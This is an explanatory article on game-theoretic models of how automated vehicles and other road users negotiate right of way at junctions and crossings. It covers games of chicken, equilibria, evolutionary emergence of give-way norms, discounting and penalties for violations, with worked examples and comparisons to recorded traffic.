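# Game Models of Right-of-Way Negotiation Between Automated Vehicles and Other Road Users

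## Why giving way is a game, and what discounting means in it

Right of way, also called priority, is the entitlement, by law or custom, to pass first through a place where the paths of two road users cross or merge. Traffic engineers call such a place a conflict point. The road user entitled to pass first is the priority holder. An encounter is one meeting at a conflict point, from first sight until the last party has passed. Where no traffic light sets the order of passing, road users settle it among themselves by rules, speed, position and small signals such as a wave.

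*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2019) cites US government figures that link more than a quarter of fatal crashes to intersections, and about half of those to intersections with neither signals nor signs. Automated vehicles, which are driven by software, also have to negotiate right of way with other road users. They may never get across if they drive too cautiously, and may hit something if they drive too boldly. Since the best move for each party depends on what the other does, researchers describe the encounter with game theory, the mathematics of interdependent decisions. They use the models to plan how an automated vehicle should drive and to simulate the traffic in which engineers test it.

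### What the rules settle and what they leave open

Priority to the right is the simplest rule. Under the *Convention on Road Traffic*, the 1968 Vienna treaty on which many national traffic codes are based, drivers in countries that drive on the right must give way at an ordinary junction to vehicles approaching from their right. Countries that drive on the left may set their own rule. Priority depends only on the direction of approach, so a driver who reaches the junction a little later, but from the right, still goes first.

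At an all-way stop, a common arrangement in North America, every approach has a stop sign. Under Manitoba Public Insurance's *Driver's Handbook*, the Canadian province's official manual, the vehicle that stops first goes first, and if two stop together, the one on the left yields to the one on the right. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* applies the same order of priority to junctions with no signs.

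Whether a driver must give way at a pedestrian crossing depends on where the pedestrian is standing. In Great Britain, under The Highway Code's *Introduction*, drivers "MUST" give way to pedestrians on a zebra crossing but only "should" give way to people waiting beside it. The capitals mark a legal requirement, and ignoring it is an offence. "Should" marks advice, though a court may still use it as evidence in establishing liability. A pedestrian therefore strengthens her claim to priority by stepping onto the crossing.

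This leaves drivers much to negotiate, partly because of how "give way" is defined. Under the *Convention on Road Traffic*, a driver gives way by not advancing if doing so might force other drivers to change speed or direction "abruptly". A driver who pulls out and only makes the driver with priority ease off the accelerator has followed the rule, so the two have to work out on the spot how much slowing the driver with priority will accept.

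Order of arrival doesn't settle priority much more reliably, because two drivers may each believe they stopped first. Manitoba Public Insurance advises drivers to roll slowly forward to show their intent, which is close to an official instruction to negotiate. The California Vehicle Code (*2024 California Code*) requires a driver approaching an intersection to yield to any vehicle that has already entered it from another road, so a driver can gain the right of way by entering first. If four cars arrive together from four directions, each has another car on its right. Li and colleagues point out that priority then runs in a circle and the cars may deadlock.

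At crossings without traffic lights, the Convention requires drivers to approach slowly enough not to endanger anyone using the crossing or about to use it, and forbids pedestrians to step out without considering the distance and speed of approaching vehicles. Under Rule H2 of the Highway Code, in force since 2022, drivers should also give way to pedestrians who are crossing, or waiting to cross, a side road the driver is turning into. *Yield decisions and perceived right-of-way at junctions* (Poulter, O'Toole and Christie, 2026) cites an observational study in London in which only 31% of drivers turning into a side road complied.

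In two online experiments, 584 UK drivers saw photographs of junctions for 1.5 seconds each, then rated how likely they were to give way and who had priority. Drivers who knew of the rule change were more inclined to give way and to say the pedestrian had priority. White stripes across the side road had the same effect, although these stripes create no legal duty to stop. Ratings of photographs may not match how people drive, but if markings without legal force can change who people think has priority, two road users who meet can easily disagree about it.

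*Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of interaction models, distinguishes legal norms from social norms, the informal habits by which drivers make themselves predictable. In congested traffic, the law forbids a driver who is changing lanes from hitting anyone, but it does not specify who should make room for whom. An automated vehicle can also confuse other drivers by obeying the law literally, for example by waiting a full three seconds at a stop sign.

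### A game of chicken, in seconds

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each chooses whether to swerve or hold course. The game also applies to drivers whose paths cross. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (2026), a benchmark for social negotiation in driving, treats a standoff between two cars at a T-junction as a game of chicken.

Suppose drivers A and B would reach a conflict point at the same moment, and each must choose to go or wait without knowing the other's choice. The payoff is the number a model assigns to an outcome for one road user, here in seconds gained or lost. A driver who waits loses 1 second, whether or not the other goes. A driver who goes while the other waits loses nothing. If both go, they crash and each loses U seconds, where U is the crash cost, meaning the loss from a collision expressed in the same unit as delay.

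| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | A: −U, B: −U | A: 0, B: −1 |
| **A waits** | A: −1, B: 0 | A: −1, B: −1 |

Let U be 100. Nobody would trade a real crash for a hundred seconds of delay, but the number keeps the arithmetic easy.

A's best choice now depends entirely on what B does, but this is not true of every traffic game. Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, give a merging example. If B merges early, vehicle A gets 2 by yielding and 1 by accelerating. If B merges late, A gets 5 by yielding and 3 by accelerating. Yielding is better for A in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy. A driver who has a dominant strategy can ignore the other party's plans, but Lin and Tian add that such strategies are rare in realistic traffic.

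When no player has a dominant strategy, the usual tool is the Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. "A goes, B waits" is an equilibrium because A would lose 1 second instead of none by waiting, and B would lose 100 seconds instead of 1 by going. "B goes, A waits" is another, by the same reasoning. "Both wait" is not an equilibrium, because either driver could save a second by going. "Both go" is not one either, because either driver could save 99 seconds by waiting.

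There is a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy picks among actions with fixed probabilities, as if the driver rolled a die at each junction. Say B goes with probability p. If A goes, her expected loss is p × U, because she loses U when B also goes and nothing otherwise. If A waits, she loses 1 second for certain. She is willing to mix only if the two are equal:

p × U = 1, so p = 1/U.

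The same holds for B with the roles exchanged. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver independently goes with probability 1/U, so they crash with probability 1/U². With U = 100, each goes once in 100 encounters and they crash once in 10,000. Both wait in about 98% of encounters.

The mixed equilibrium is a poor way to run a junction. Each driver loses 1 second on average, so the pair loses 2, while in either of the other equilibria the pair loses 1 second and never crashes. The mixed equilibrium is also implausible when crash costs differ, because the party with more to lose goes more often. B goes with the probability that leaves A indifferent between going and giving way, so that probability depends on A's crash cost and not on B's. If a pedestrian has a crash cost of 1,000 and a driver has one of 100, the driver goes once in 1,000 encounters and the pedestrian once in 100.

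A priority rule selects one of the two equilibria in which one driver goes and the other waits. If both drivers know that the car on the right goes first, and each expects the other to follow the rule, neither can gain by deviating. The crash risk in the model then falls to zero without enforcement. Which rule they follow matters little for safety, as long as they follow the same one. If each believes the rule gives him the right of way, both go and they crash.

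If the other driver yields with probability q, the priority holder loses (1 − q) × U on average by going and 1 by waiting, so the holder is better off going only if q is greater than 1 − 1/U. With U = 100 that threshold is 99%, and with a more realistic value for a crash it is higher still. At the London figure of 31% compliance with Rule H2, a pedestrian who stepped in front of turning cars relying on the rule alone would lose 69 seconds on average to save 1. A legal entitlement is therefore worth little in the game until the holder has some sign that the other party will honour it. In practice, pedestrians watch whether the car slows, and drivers watch whether the pedestrian leans forward.

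Automated vehicles have the opposite problem. If a vehicle always waits, other road users do best by always going. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) describes how people quickly learn that they can push in front of a robot that stops for every obstacle.

### Games with an order of play, with levels and with time

The one-shot game leaves out who moves first, how far each driver thinks ahead about the other, and what happens between when they first see each other and when they pass. A separate family of models deals with each of these.

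In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one player chooses first and the other responds. If A can commit to going, for instance by visibly keeping her speed, B's best response is to wait, and A gets the equilibrium she prefers. Li and colleagues use this asymmetry to build the right of way into their simulated drivers. In each pair of vehicles, the leader is the one clearly nearer to the entrance of the intersection, or to its exit once both are inside. If a driver can't tell which is nearer, the vehicle on the right leads. If that doesn't decide it, a vehicle going straight leads over one that is turning. If the two are still tied, both drivers treat themselves as followers and drive conservatively.

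Because drivers cannot react instantly, the follower in this model acts without waiting to see the leader's move, choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. In the numerical game, the worst result of going is −100 and the worst result of waiting is −1, so the follower waits, and the leader, who can work this out, goes. In the full model, a follower may enter the junction while the leader is still inside if their movements hardly conflict. The weakness of such models is in how they assign the roles of leader and follower. Wang and colleagues observe that there is no unique way to decide who leads, and that researchers have used different criteria for the same driving task.

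Level-k reasoning drops the assumption that the players fully understand each other's reasoning. A level-0 driver follows some simple rule, a level-1 driver responds as well as possible to a level-0 driver, a level-2 driver to a level-1 driver, and so on. If the level-0 driver in the numerical game drives through as if the road were empty, level 1 waits, level 2 expects a waiting opponent and goes, and level 3 waits again. Any two drivers one level apart pass smoothly, but two level-1 drivers both wait, and two level-2 drivers crash because each is certain that the other will stop. Wang and colleagues see the same danger in driving policies that a computer learns level by level, because the behaviour of the other drivers stays fixed while one driver learns, and the resulting policy may be risky.

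A Markov game models the encounter as a series of steps. At each step, the current state and all the players' actions determine the payoffs and the probability of each possible next state. For two cars nearing a junction, the state might be their distances and speeds, and the actions might be to brake, hold speed or accelerate. A choice made 30 metres from the junction is not final. If both cars slow down, they get closer without settling who goes first and must choose again at their new, lower speeds, as in Sequential Chicken, the step-by-step version of chicken. Early braking also acts as a signal, because it gives the other driver information before either car reaches the conflict point.

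### Two kinds of discounting

When payoffs arrive at different times, a model needs a way to weigh later payoffs against immediate ones. It can do this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff once for each step into the future. With a factor of 1, future payoffs count in full, and with a factor of 0, only the present step counts. Research on giving way uses discounting for two quite different purposes.

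The discount factor within an encounter, γ, is how much a driver values a payoff one step ahead relative to the same payoff now. A payoff t steps ahead counts for γ^t times its full value. Suppose that each step lasts 1 second, that a driver feels the cost of waiting at once, and that any crash is 3 seconds away. The crash cost of 100 then shrinks to about 73 with γ = 0.9 and to 12.5 with γ = 0.5. If both drivers discount with γ = 0.5, each goes with probability 1/12.5, or 8%, in the mixed equilibrium, and they crash in 64 encounters out of 10,000, compared with 1 without discounting.

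Whether a low γ makes drivers pushier or more cautious depends on which payoffs the modeller places early and which late. Here it made them pushier because the penalty for going came late. If pushing ahead instead means hard acceleration and a fright now, while the second of time saved arrives only on the far side of the junction, a low γ shrinks the gain and favours waiting. A reader therefore needs to check the timing of the payoffs before interpreting the word "short-sighted".

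Values of γ from different models can't be compared directly if their time steps differ. A factor of 0.9 per second is mild, but 0.9 per tenth of a second is equivalent to about 0.35 per second. Many models also include rewards for only a fixed number of steps. Li and colleagues sum discounted rewards over such a prediction horizon, so anything beyond it has no weight, however high the discount factor.

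The discount factor across encounters, δ, is the weight a driver gives the next encounter relative to the present one. It matters when the same parties meet repeatedly, or when what a driver does today changes how others treat him tomorrow. For example, a driver might save 1 second by pushing ahead this morning, but lose an average of 0.25 seconds in every later encounter because his neighbour no longer makes room for him. The discounted later losses add up to 0.25 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 0.25 × δ/(1 − δ) seconds. Pushing ahead is worthwhile if δ = 0.5, when these losses total 0.25 seconds, but not if δ = 0.9, when they total 2.25 seconds. The gain and the losses are equal at δ = 0.8.

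A low δ need not mean impatience, because δ also depends on the chance of meeting again. Two strangers at a city junction have a δ near zero however patient they are, but their γ may still be near 1, since both care a great deal about a crash 3 seconds from now. Neighbours on a single-track lane may have a high δ. It is harder to assign a δ to an automated fleet. Its passengers will probably never see a given pedestrian again, but its operator deals with the same townspeople every day, and they will use what they learn from one vehicle when they meet the next.

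Notation varies from paper to paper. Wang and colleagues write γ for the discount factor of a Markov game, which is the most common usage. Li and colleagues call their discount factor λ, and use γ for a driver's action and δ for a difference in distance too small for a driver to perceive. Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, use γ for how much of a preference carries over from one step of deliberation to the next, so their factor applies to the past. From here on, γ means discounting within an encounter and δ means discounting across encounters, whatever symbols the original papers use.

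### What to ask of each model

Three questions help in judging a model of this kind, and all three apply to the cases that follow. One is whether and how the model includes the right-of-way norm. Li and colleagues build it into the roles. Other modellers add a penalty to the payoffs for taking another's right of way, or leave the norm out and see whether drivers who care only about delay and crashes settle on an order by themselves. A model with the norm built in may predict traffic well, but it can't easily explain why people keep the norm.

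It also matters which of the two discount factors the model contains, whether the researchers chose its value or estimated it from behaviour, and whether a higher value makes the simulated road users more likely to yield or to push ahead.

The Nash equilibrium has already done badly in a test of whether people behave as the model predicts. Kalantari and colleagues linked a driving simulator at the University of Leeds to a room where a pedestrian walks in a projected street, so that 32 pairs of participants could interact safely. Each pair completed 40 trials, with or without a zebra crossing and with the car between 3 and 7 seconds away. The experimenters told both participants that they were late for an important meeting but wanted to stay safe.

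The researchers then compared four game models, combining two payoff formulas with two ways of solving the game. One way was the mixed-strategy equilibrium. The other was behavioural, with each party gradually building up a preference while guessing at the other's. The best behavioural model predicted who passed first with an error 70% lower than the baseline equilibrium model at zebra crossings, and 67% lower at unmarked ones. Kalantari and colleagues conclude that road users cannot be expected to follow the Nash equilibrium. Their better model is still a game, because it has payoffs for risk and delay and each party takes the other's likely choice into account.

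## How a give-way rule can arise and hold: a simulated junction

A shared priority rule settles the game of chicken, but the game does not determine which rule drivers will adopt or how they will all come to share it. The law only partly explains this. Sugden observed in *Spontaneous Order* (1989) that British drivers almost always keep left, although they often break other traffic laws, such as the one on seat belts. Keeping left needs little enforcement because anyone who drives on the right soon meets oncoming traffic.

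Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, used a simulation to test whether give-way rules can arise and last in the same way. Cars drive on two roads that cross on a 7 × 7 grid. At each time step a car goes forward or stops, and it perceives only one cell to its left, one to its right and two straight ahead. At the start the cars have no rules for meeting one another, so they crash.

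### A rule as a ban on going

When two cars collide, a program that monitors the junction stores the situation from one time step earlier as a game with a role for each car. In the basic case, role 1 is the car on the left and role 2 is the car on the right. Both cars went and crashed, so "go" is the action to restrict.

A norm in this model has two parts: a description of the situation in which it applies, and a list of the actions it bans for each role. Banning "go" for neither role, one role or both gives four norms:

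- Never give way: both cars may go.
- Give way to the right: the car on the left may not go.
- Give way to the left: the car on the right may not go.
- Give way always: neither car may go.

The program assigns each norm to a quarter of the cars. Crashes continue at first because cars with different norms meet. For example, if the car on the left gives way only to cars on its left, and the car on the right gives way only to cars on its right, neither has to give way and both go.

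A car in this model always obeys the norm it holds. The norm bans taking another's right of way, which removes that move from the car's options, whereas a penalty would leave it available. Since a car cannot choose to disobey its norm at the junction, compliance here means that it has no reason to swap that norm for another.

### How the better rules spread

A car receives a reward of 1 if it moves forward safely, 0.7 if it stops and avoids a crash, and 0 if it crashes. Compared with moving forward safely, stopping lowers the reward by 0.3 and crashing lowers it by 1. A crash is therefore only about 3.3 times as bad as a stop, compared with 100 times in the chicken example above. Morales and colleagues nevertheless describe such cars as highly averse to colliding.

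The reward for stopping is the same whether or not the other car stops too. The economist Robert Sugden (2005), in *Coordination*, instead assumes that both drivers do worse if both slow down than if only one does, because they reach the crossroads without having settled who has priority.

The program averages the rewards that cars earn under each pairing of norms to get a payoff for that pairing. It then uses these payoffs to compute each norm's fitness, which is the payoff a car can expect from holding that norm, given how common the other norms are. The table shows the expected payoffs, calculated from the three rewards, when one of two cars must stop. Each entry is the payoff to a car with the row's norm when it meets cars with the column's norm and is on the left half the time.

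| | Meets "never" | Meets "to the right" | Meets "to the left" | Meets "always" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Never give way** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Give way to the right** | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| **Give way to the left** | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| **Give way always** | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

At the end of each round of 200 time steps, norms with above-average fitness gain followers and the others lose them. If F is a norm's share of the cars, f its fitness and Θ the average fitness of all cars, then

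new share = F + F × (f − Θ).

Suppose that half the cars never give way and half give way to the right. The fitness of "never" is the average of 0 and 0.5, or 0.25. The fitness of "to the right" is the average of 0.35 and 0.85, or 0.6. The average over all cars is 0.425, so the share of "never" falls from 50% to about 41% and the share of "to the right" rises to about 59%. Biologists use equations of this kind, called replicator dynamics, to model reproduction. Morales and colleagues interpret them as imitation, in which drivers copy others who seem to do well.

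### What makes a rule stable

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy in 1972, in a chapter on the evolution of fighting. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, a few newcomers with any other strategy do worse. More exactly, either residents earn more against each other than newcomers earn against them, or both earn the same against residents and residents earn more against newcomers than newcomers earn against each other.

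The columns of the table show which norms are stable. Where everyone gives way to the right, each car earns 0.85. This norm is stable because a newcomer would earn less with any other rule in the table: 0.7 if it always gives way, 0.5 if it never does, and 0.35 if it gives way to the left. "Give way to the left" is stable for the same reason. "Give way always" is unstable because its followers earn 0.7, while a newcomer that never gives way would earn 1. "Never give way" is also unstable because its followers crash into each other and earn nothing, while a newcomer that always gives way would earn 0.7.

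Both stable norms depend on which side the other car is on. The side doesn't affect what a car stands to lose, but both cars can perceive it, and that is enough to give them opposite moves. Without the two side norms, a mixture of cars that never give way and cars that always do can persist. This is the population version of the mixed equilibrium in the game of chicken. Morales and colleagues put the split at 50/50, though the rewards alone would balance it at 30% "never" and 70% "always".

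Whether the cars settle on giving way to the left or to the right depends on which group is larger at the start. A car does well when it meets one that follows the same rule and badly when it meets one that follows the other. The two rules have equal payoffs when the groups are the same size. Otherwise the larger group has the higher payoff, so it grows until it has taken over.

### What the simulated cars settled on

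Morales and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times and stopped each run when every norm's share had stayed the same for 30 rounds. The program counts any change in the surrounding cells as a new game, so it found 64 different games, which fall into four types.

| Type of game | Number of games | Situation | Norms at the end of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stop | 12 | Two cars' paths cross and one must stop | Give way to the right 49%, to the left 51% |
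| Double-stop | 7 | A wreck blocks both cars | Give way always 100% |
| Prevention | 40 | A car follows another that may stop | Stop 90%, go 10% |
| Traffic jam | 5 | A car queues behind a stationary one | Stop 100% |

The single-stop percentages are averages over the 12 games, so in a typical game about 490 runs ended with priority to the right and 510 with priority to the left. A nearly even split makes sense if nothing at the junction favours either side and early luck creates the majority.

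In the double-stop games, any car that goes hits the wreck, so "give way always" is the only stable norm and spreads from a single car. This norm has little to do with priority. In the prevention games, the car in front does not always stop, so going is sometimes worth the risk. The paper's results table swaps the 90% and 10%, but its text and later tests support the figures given here.

In an earlier, simpler version by Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, *Evolutionary Synthesis of Stable Normative Systems*, the results split less evenly between left and right. Cars broke their norms one time in ten and were not penalised for stopping. Of 500 runs, 67% ended with a full set of norms for giving way to the right and 18% with a full set for the left. The rest ended with nearly complete sets for one side or the other, so no population mixed the two. The paper doesn't explain why giving way to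 the right was more common.

The results also depend on how heavily stopping is penalized. When Morales and colleagues set the reward for stopping to 0, a stop was as bad as a crash, and the cars ended up never giving way and avoided no collisions. With rewards between 0.1 and 0.3, they avoided up to 80%. At 0.7 and 0.8, they always found a suitable norm for the two-car games but still avoided at most 93% of collisions, because some cars kept following too closely. At 1, stopping carried no penalty, so every car always gave way and traffic stood still.

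Which norm emerges at the junction also depends on how the cars behind are driven. Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2018), in *Off-line synthesis of evolutionarily stable normative systems*, allowed cars to accelerate and had them drive aggressively until they reached the junction, so a car that stopped to give way was at risk from the car behind. The populations settled on a different norm, in which one of the two cars speeds up and clears the junction first. This was the car from the left in half the runs and the car from the right in the other half.

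To test stability, Morales and colleagues started 100 simulations with every car following one of the evolved sets of norms, and added cars with random alternatives in each of 400 rounds. The original set won every time. The fitness formula, as printed in both the 2017 and 2018 papers, may have helped it, because it multiplies a norm's payoff by its share of the population and so puts any new norm at a disadvantage simply because it is rare. The payoffs in the first table leave out that factor and still favour the two side norms.

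Morales and colleagues calculate that at least half the cars would have to switch sides to overturn a norm. This threshold assumes that cars meet at random and all adapt. Lopez (2015), in *Modeling emergence of norms in multi-agent systems by applying tipping points ideas*, simulated 100 agents who all drove on one side of the road, then made ten of them keep to the other side. The rest, who gave more weight to well-connected neighbours, changed sides fastest when those ten held the most influential positions in the network. If some cars never adapt, far fewer than half may therefore be enough to overturn a norm.

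### A discount on the past

Morales and colleagues discount past rewards by a factor β, which they set to 0.8. They also tried values from 1 down to 0.1 and report similar results. When the program estimates the payoff of a pairing of norms, it gives the latest reward a weight of 1, the one before it β, the one before that β², and so on, then divides the weighted sum by the total of the weights. Because β does not discount future payoffs, the similar results do not show that give-way rules arise among patient and impatient drivers alike.

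Suppose a car following another has gone ahead four times, safely the first three times and with a crash the fourth, for rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. With β = 1, the estimate is the plain average, 0.75, which is higher than the 0.7 for stopping. With β = 0.8, it drops to about 0.66, so stopping looks better. With β = 0.1, it is 0.1, because the crash gets almost all the weight.

β measures how quickly past results lose their influence on the program. The model has no γ or δ because each game lasts one step and gives its result immediately, and no car's choice takes into account which car it will meet next.

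The test shows that the norms don't depend much on the length of memory used to estimate payoffs. This is to be expected in the single-stop games. When two cars that give way to the right meet, the one on the left gets 0.7 and the one on the right gets 1 nearly every time, so changing the weights barely changes the average. In the 2018 version, Morales and colleagues dropped β, took a plain average and cleared the memory before each round. The split between right and left was again 49% to 51%.

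The model shows that a give-way rule can hold even if drivers aren't far-sighted, because following the rule benefits them in the same encounter. Even two strangers who will never meet again (δ = 0) have reason to follow it. The model can't show whether far-sighted drivers yield more.

### Order without police

The simulation has no police or fines, so its results support the view that a priority convention can sustain itself. They also suggest how drivers who habitually go first might come to see priority as their right. Sugden (2005) argues in *Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* that a rule tends to gain moral force when nearly everyone follows it and each follower is better off if others do too. Both conditions hold at a junction where everyone gives way to the right.

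The simulation provides weaker evidence about how real drivers acquire such a rule. It relies on a central program that monitors every encounter, writes the possible norms and distributes them, and real drivers have no equivalent. Morales and colleagues also did not compare their results with real traffic, whereas later researchers have fitted evolutionary models to road data.

The simulated cars also all have the same rewards, and each is on the left about as often as on the right, so a car that waits now will go first another time. But a crash would be far worse for a pedestrian crossing a side road than for a driver turning into it, and one of them may do most of the waiting. Either "driver first" or "pedestrian first" could sustain itself between them, and if so, a new law would have to change what most people expect before it changed what they do. That may be one reason so few drivers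 in the London study gave way as Rule H2 advises.

A norm spreads in this model only if it benefits the cars that follow it. Cars that place no value on avoiding crashes never adopt a norm that prevents them, however much everyone else would gain. Morales and colleagues planned to add sanctions for breaking norms so that norms could arise in such populations too.

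## A penalty for taking another's right of way

*A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) deducts a fixed amount from the safety payoff of a road user who breaks the priority rule. The penalty makes violations less attractive but still possible, which is necessary in a model that aims to predict real drivers. The cars in Morales and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, could not break their norm.

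### A junction game in three moves

Two road users meet at a junction. Both choose at the same moment whether to wait or proceed, and they choose again every 1.3 seconds over a 4-second horizon, so each makes three moves. A moving car that waits brakes to a stop, and one that proceeds holds its speed or accelerates. A pedestrian chooses among walking speeds. The possible sequences of moves form a game tree that branches at every choice.

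Each move has two payoffs. Safety runs from −1 to 1 and rises with the smallest gap between the two road users. Progress runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the distance covered. If a move's safety is at or below the road user's safety threshold, only safety counts. Otherwise, only progress counts. More cautious road users have higher thresholds. Sarkar and colleagues use five thresholds, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5.

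Breaking the priority rule lowers the safety payoff by 0.25, but this changes the driver's overall payoff only if it leaves safety at or below the driver's threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0. If going without priority has a safety value of 0.2, the deduction lowers it to −0.05, so safety determines the overall payoff, which is negative. If the safety value is 0.5, the deduction lowers it to 0.25, so progress still determines the overall payoff and the violation has no effect on it. The Vienna Convention's definition of giving way similarly allows minor interference.

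For cautious drivers, the formula as printed can reward a violation. Suppose a driver with a threshold of 0.5 considers a move with safety 0.7 and progress 0.3. Without the deduction, the payoff equals the progress value, 0.3. The deduction lowers safety to 0.45, which is below the threshold, so the payoff equals the safety value instead and rises to 0.45. This can't happen with thresholds of 0 or less, because progress is never negative.

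The discount factor γ is 0.5 per move, or about 0.59 per second, which is low enough to change what a driver prefers. Suppose a driver with a threshold of 0 can push ahead, making progress of 0.6 on each of the first two moves and then having a near miss with a safety value of −0.8. If he hangs back instead, he makes progress of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. Without discounting, pushing ahead is worth 0.4 and hanging back 0.8. Sarkar and colleagues multiply the three payoffs by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which makes pushing ahead worth 0.35 and hanging back 0.15. This example leaves out a payoff that the model adds for the 4 seconds after the last move. As in the earlier chicken example, discounting favours pushing ahead because the danger comes last. Sarkar and colleagues used 0.5 in every game, so their results do not show how much discounting matters.

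### How large the penalty has to be

The game of chicken shows what a penalty can achieve in general. This calculation extends the earlier numerical example and does not come from Sarkar and colleagues. Driver A now has priority and driver B does not. A driver who waits still loses 1 second and a crash counts as a loss of U seconds, but B also incurs a penalty of τ seconds whenever he goes.

| | B goes | B waits |
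|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | A: −U, B: −U − τ | A: 0, B: −1 |
| **A waits** | A: −1, B: −τ | A: −1, B: −1 |

If τ is greater than 1, waiting is B's dominant strategy, because B loses more by going than by waiting, whatever A does. A can work this out and goes, so the norm holds and nobody crashes.

If τ is less than 1, B still does better by going when A waits. "B goes, A waits" therefore remains an equilibrium alongside "A goes, B waits", and the mixed equilibrium survives too. The penalty doesn't affect A's payoffs, so A is still indifferent only when B goes with probability 1/U. Now let A go with probability p. B loses τ + p × U on average by going and 1 by waiting. He is willing to mix only if these are equal:

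τ + p × U = 1, so p = (1 − τ)/U.

In the mixed equilibrium, then, a small penalty makes the priority holder, A, go less often and does not deter the violator, B. The penalty makes going worse for B, so it is worth the risk to him only if A is less likely to go. With U = 100 and τ = 0.5, B still goes once in 100 encounters, but A goes only once in 200. Crashes fall from 1 in 10,000 encounters to 1 in 20,000, but when only one of them goes, it is B about two times out of three.

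People may never play this equilibrium, given how badly equilibrium models predicted what the pairs in the Leeds simulator did. The condition for dominance is more useful. A penalty secures the norm only if it is larger than the delay the violator avoids. If B would otherwise wait 10 seconds for a gap, τ has to exceed 10. A fixed penalty can therefore deter violations when the wait is short but fail to deter them when it is long.

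### Claiming, giving up and taking priority

Sarkar and colleagues classify simulated road users' strategies for handling priority by what a road user does first and whether they then change their behavior in response to the other. "Adherence" means following the right-of-way rule, "relinquishment" means giving up one's own priority, and "violation" means taking someone else's.

| First action | Unresponsive | Responsive |
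|---|---|---|
| **Adherence:** priority holder goes | Keeps going even if the other goes too | Slows, stops or hurries if the other goes too |
| **Relinquishment:** priority holder waits | Keeps waiting even if the other also waits | Goes after all if the other keeps waiting |
| **Adherence:** road user without priority waits | Keeps waiting | Goes if the holder does not |
| **Violation:** road user without priority goes | Keeps going even if the holder claims priority | Backs off, or speeds up to get clear |

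A road user who has priority and follows the rule is "assertive" if she accelerates hard to deter others, and a violation with hard acceleration is "aggressive". Road users can also change their path. For example, a pedestrian and a turning car may both start, then both stop for each other, until the pedestrian walks around the back of the car. Sarkar and colleagues treat such a deadlock as an outcome of the two strategies.

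An unresponsive road user may still be aware of the other. A pedestrian who keeps walking at a steady pace may not have seen the turning car, or she may have seen it and expect the driver to stop when it is clear that she won't. In the simulations, priority holders mostly used unresponsive strategies, even though the model does not include distraction.

Sarkar and colleagues set their games at a New York City intersection and used every pairing of the five thresholds with a range of starting speeds. In 1,250 games, a pedestrian with priority had just started to cross in front of a car turning right. In another 2,500 games, a car turning right had priority over one turning left.

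They solved the games in two ways. In the level-k version, both players reason at level 1, while a level-0 player picks the move with the best possible outcome and ignores what could go wrong. Level-1 players also make mistakes, though they make serious ones less often. In the equilibrium version, neither player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy at any point in the tree. In both versions, each player knows the other's threshold.

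In the pedestrian games, by law, the pedestrian should walk on and the car should wait. This was the most common outcome in the level-k games, at about 30%, but it happened in fewer than 10% of the equilibrium games. In both versions, the pedestrian and the car often waited for each other. In both versions of the two-car games, the car with priority often waited while the other turned in front of it.

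A deduction of 0.25 thus still allowed many violations. It is unclear how many it prevented, because Sarkar and colleagues report no games with a different penalty or with none. The percentages also do not predict how often people yield, because the simulation gives extremely cautious and extremely reckless road users the same weight as moderate ones, who are probably more common on real streets.

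The links between risk tolerance and behaviour may be more useful to an automated vehicle. Pedestrians who tolerated more risk claimed their priority and kept walking more often. When drivers with priority faced a determined violator, those at the second most cautious of the five thresholds were the most likely to start and then give way. The most cautious drivers tended not to start at all, while those who tolerated more risk tended to keep going. An automated vehicle that sees another driver start and then hesitate can therefore guess that the driver tolerates less risk than one who keeps going.

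### How the models fit recorded traffic

Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021) followed up with *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, which compared several models with traffic recorded at a busy Canadian intersection and at intersections in Germany. They extracted 1,678 games between a turning car and an oncoming one, with a move every 2 seconds over 6 seconds. The payoffs are again safety and progress, but with no deduction for taking another's right of way. A higher driver-type number means more tolerance of risk in the first paper and more caution in the second.

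In the two simplest models, a driver follows a rule that ignores the other driver's reasoning. Under the accommodating rule, he waits if waiting is safe enough by his own standard, and otherwise proceeds. Under the non-accommodating rule, he proceeds if that is safe enough, and otherwise waits. The new level-k model uses these two rules at level 0, and its level-1 driver watches the other car to narrow down how cautious that car's driver is. Two equilibrium models allow for imperfect choices. One allows any action that is safe enough for the driver, and the other allows most actions of the same type as the equilibrium action, whether waiting or proceeding.

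The table shows the percentage of games in which each model could reproduce what the drivers did.

| Model | Canada, left turns (1,103) | Canada, right turns (311) | Germany, left turns (187) | Germany, right turns (77) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating rule | 82 | 91 | 92 | 82 |
| Non-accommodating rule | 18 | 9 | 8 | 18 |
| Earlier level-k model | 18 | 43 | 38 | 44 |
| New level-k model | 55 | 65 | 51 | 53 |
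| Equilibrium, any safe enough action | 69 | 90 | 70 | 53 |
| Equilibrium, same type of action | 30 | 45 | 22 | 27 |

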